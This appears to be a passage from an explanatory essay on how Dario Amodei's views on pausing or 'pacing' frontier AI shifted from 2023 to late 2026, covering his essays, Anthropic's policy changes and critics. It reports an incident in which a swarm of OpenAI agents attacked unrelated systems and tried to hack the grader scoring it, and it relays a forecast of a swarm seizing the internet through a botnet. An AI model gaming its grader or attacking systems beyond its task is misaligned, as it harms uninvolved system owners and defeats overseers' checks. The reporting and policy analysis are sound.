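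Refusing to sign was just as ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, also declined to sign the pause letter, according to Mallaby, but his reason was nearly the opposite of Amodei's. He wanted governments to ban frontier development outright.

Although the Statement was one sentence long, at least one signer misread it. Two days after its release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and resolved to stop signing group statements.

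Hassabis thought "long and hard" before signing and would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI. He told Mallaby that he signed to counter people who said there was no risk, and that he had no idea how large the risk was or when it might arrive.

Amodei described the Statement to the Senate in terms much like Schneier's mild reading of it. But unlike Schneier, he had said two weeks before the hearing that he considered existential risk real. That remark is better evidence of what he believed than his signature on the Statement.

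## How has his position on slowing AI changed since 2023?

Amodei still opposed a pause in August 2025, when he said he was "not at all an advocate" of one because geopolitical rivals would keep building and investors had already committed so much capital. He had raised the problem of rivals with the Senate in 2023, but the argument about capital was new. It is a weak argument because the amount invested doesn't affect whether a pause would make anyone safer.

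That October, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. No AI company leader had signed when the press reported on it that month, and Amodei is not known to have signed since. Less than a year later, though, he publicly asked the whole industry to slow down.

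### January to July 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei said that slower progress would be better, but that an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

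He was more pessimistic in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology was too valuable to them and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal. In 2023 he had left open whether he would accept a pause that bound everyone, but now he did not believe anyone could arrange one.

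In February, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training unilaterally if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This worry about partial pauses is reasonable, but it applied just as much in 2023, when the policy bound only Anthropic. By 2026, the company was evidently no longer willing to bind itself while it waited for others to follow.

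In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about models that help to develop their successors. According to Fudan University's summary of the evidence, the length of task that models could handle reliably was doubling about every four months, and had grown from four minutes in March 2024 to around 12 hours. The university also reported that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not yet released, had achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a code-optimisation test.

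Fudan's summary describes the post as proposing a pause in frontier development, with strict limits, in which the leading laboratories would coordinate to slow or stop training. Anthropic denied that it had called for a pause. Both accounts can be roughly right, because a company can support a mechanism for stopping together without asking anyone to stop now. Anthropic was clear that it would not stop alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing.

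Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is about how slowly politics moves. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated July 28. "Pacing" means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it, and Amodei soon used the word for his own plan.

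### The September essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government. Hours before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei was therefore under pressure from within the AI industry, and he was not the first chief executive to shift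 his position, but he attributed his change of mind to two other things.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought that, left unchecked, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all".

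The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

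The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way. The forecast is much less certain. Amodei called it "my worry" and gave no probability, and it depends on capabilities growing quickly while the safeguards and the internet's defences do not. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave damage of hundreds of billions of dollars as an example of a catastrophe, so his 2026 case for slowing down rests on a smaller and nearer danger than the extinction the Statement warned of.

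He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, roughly the access its employees have. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of its competitors.
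2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

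Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, and it doesn't slow anything by itself. It lets outsiders check whether a company that promised to slow down is doing so. The limits on speed come in the second step, which depends on competitors and governments. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

That weekend he told CBS News (2026) that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, although he had given the Senate very steep growth rates three years earlier. In the same round of interviews he described his position on China as "hawkish". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this remark as proof that Amodei was stirring up a cold war over AI.

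### What he said about the 2023 letter

In the September essay, Amodei also gave his most direct known explanation of his attitude to the pause letter. He linked to the letter and wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then". He said the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, meaning whether they reliably do what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considered current models an almost endless source of insight and said an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

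He is recalling this three years later, and the account is convenient for him because it makes both decisions right. But it fits Anthropic's argument in March 2023 that some dangers would appear only in more capable models. The reasoning is also sound. A six-month halt in 2023 would have delayed today's models by about six months without giving researchers any longer to study them before the next, more dangerous ones arrived. If the useful research can only be done at a late stage, slowing down at that stage would help more.

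The argument addresses only part of what the pause letter asked for. The letter's signers also wanted time for regulators, auditors and liability law, and none of that work required a more capable model. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. The models of 2023 were also more informative than the comparison to bacteria suggests. The biological-weapons tests that Amodei described to the Senate show that researchers could learn something important from them, though he has not contradicted himself, because those tests concerned misuse and not alignment.

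### Criticism of Amodei and Anthropic

Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, did not. He accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was not worried enough to delay the sale. In his view, every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, and the company could revise any part that hindered it.

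Karpf's best point concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators on equal pay would depend on the same funders as the company. He thought the result would probably resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

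Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the charge that he wanted the industry to regulate itself is not quite fair. But a legal requirement would not settle who pays the evaluators, or stop them from hoping for a job at the companies they evaluate.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement Amodei signed in 2023, organised another on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise the company had dropped in February. Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed it, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the signers can hardly all have had the same objection to Anthropic.

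Amodei may have had the statement in mind twelve days later, when he defended Anthropic's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He admitted "many mistakes" but thought the record supported the overall strategy, and he said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that careful practices are possible and so push competitors to copy them. He conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

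That concession comes close to the accusation in the November statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is pulling others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. He thought this was a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

### What Anthropic has done to slow itself

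Since September, outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. In the November essay, Amodei also announced two steps the company had taken that affect its speed. It delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, and Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop later ones.

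The waiting period is meant to weaken recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Normally, as soon as a better model is ready, a company can use it to develop its successor. During a waiting period, researchers have to keep using the older, less capable model. The delay recurs with each generation, so its effect accumulates.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's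 research would continue, though he suspected that his model slightly underestimated the effect. These are medians of very wide distributions from a single model, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the conclusion that delaying one training run makes little difference while research continues is more secure.

Amodei proposed legislation with much longer waits for the industry as a whole. A frontier company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend that wait substantially. The government could block a release, or even a company's internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted US states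 to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz, who criticised much else in the essay, strongly agreed with him on both points.

Lifland estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He welcomed the wait but thought it far too little. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and because that is longer than America's lead over China, it would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

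### The proposals compared

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Amodei's September essay (2026) | Amodei's November essay (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the pause starts immediately | Faster progress and the OpenAI incident justify slowing now | Each significantly more capable model starts a waiting period; unacceptable risk allows a government block |
| Duration | At least six months | No fixed term; an extra year or two would help greatly | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
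| Who is bound | All AI laboratories | Anthropic, for evaluators only; other companies once they agree or governments require it | Frontier companies, by law |
| Verification | The pause must be public and verifiable | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators and compulsory outside tests |
| Other countries | The pause includes all key actors | Coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible | Safety cooperation with China, with export controls kept in place |

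Part of the difference between Amodei's 2023 and 2026 positions comes from changed facts. In 2023, no swarm of AI agents had attacked another company's computers, and models did not yet write most of their developers' code. Amodei had told the Senate that safety test results might make a substantial slowdown necessary, so someone who still held his 2023 views could have called for one after the summer of 2026.

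In January, Amodei argued that slowing down would not work because of authoritarian countries. By September he thought that companies in democracies could slow down together without giving up America's lead, and in November he added that export controls should continue. The lead and the export controls both existed in January, so his view of rivals has changed more than the facts have. He is now willing to use some of the lead for safety, though in 2023 he had already hoped that chip controls would provide similar "breathing room". He has also stopped treating invested capital as an obstacle, although his own company has more of it at stake than ever.

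Amodei has not changed his mind about halting AI development. In November, he wrote that stopping or pausing it was still "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment is much vaguer than the 2023 promise, which specified the tests and safeguards that would determine whether to stop. The nearest equivalent is now in his proposals for legislation, which would let the government stop dangerous training runs, including those of Anthropic's competitors.
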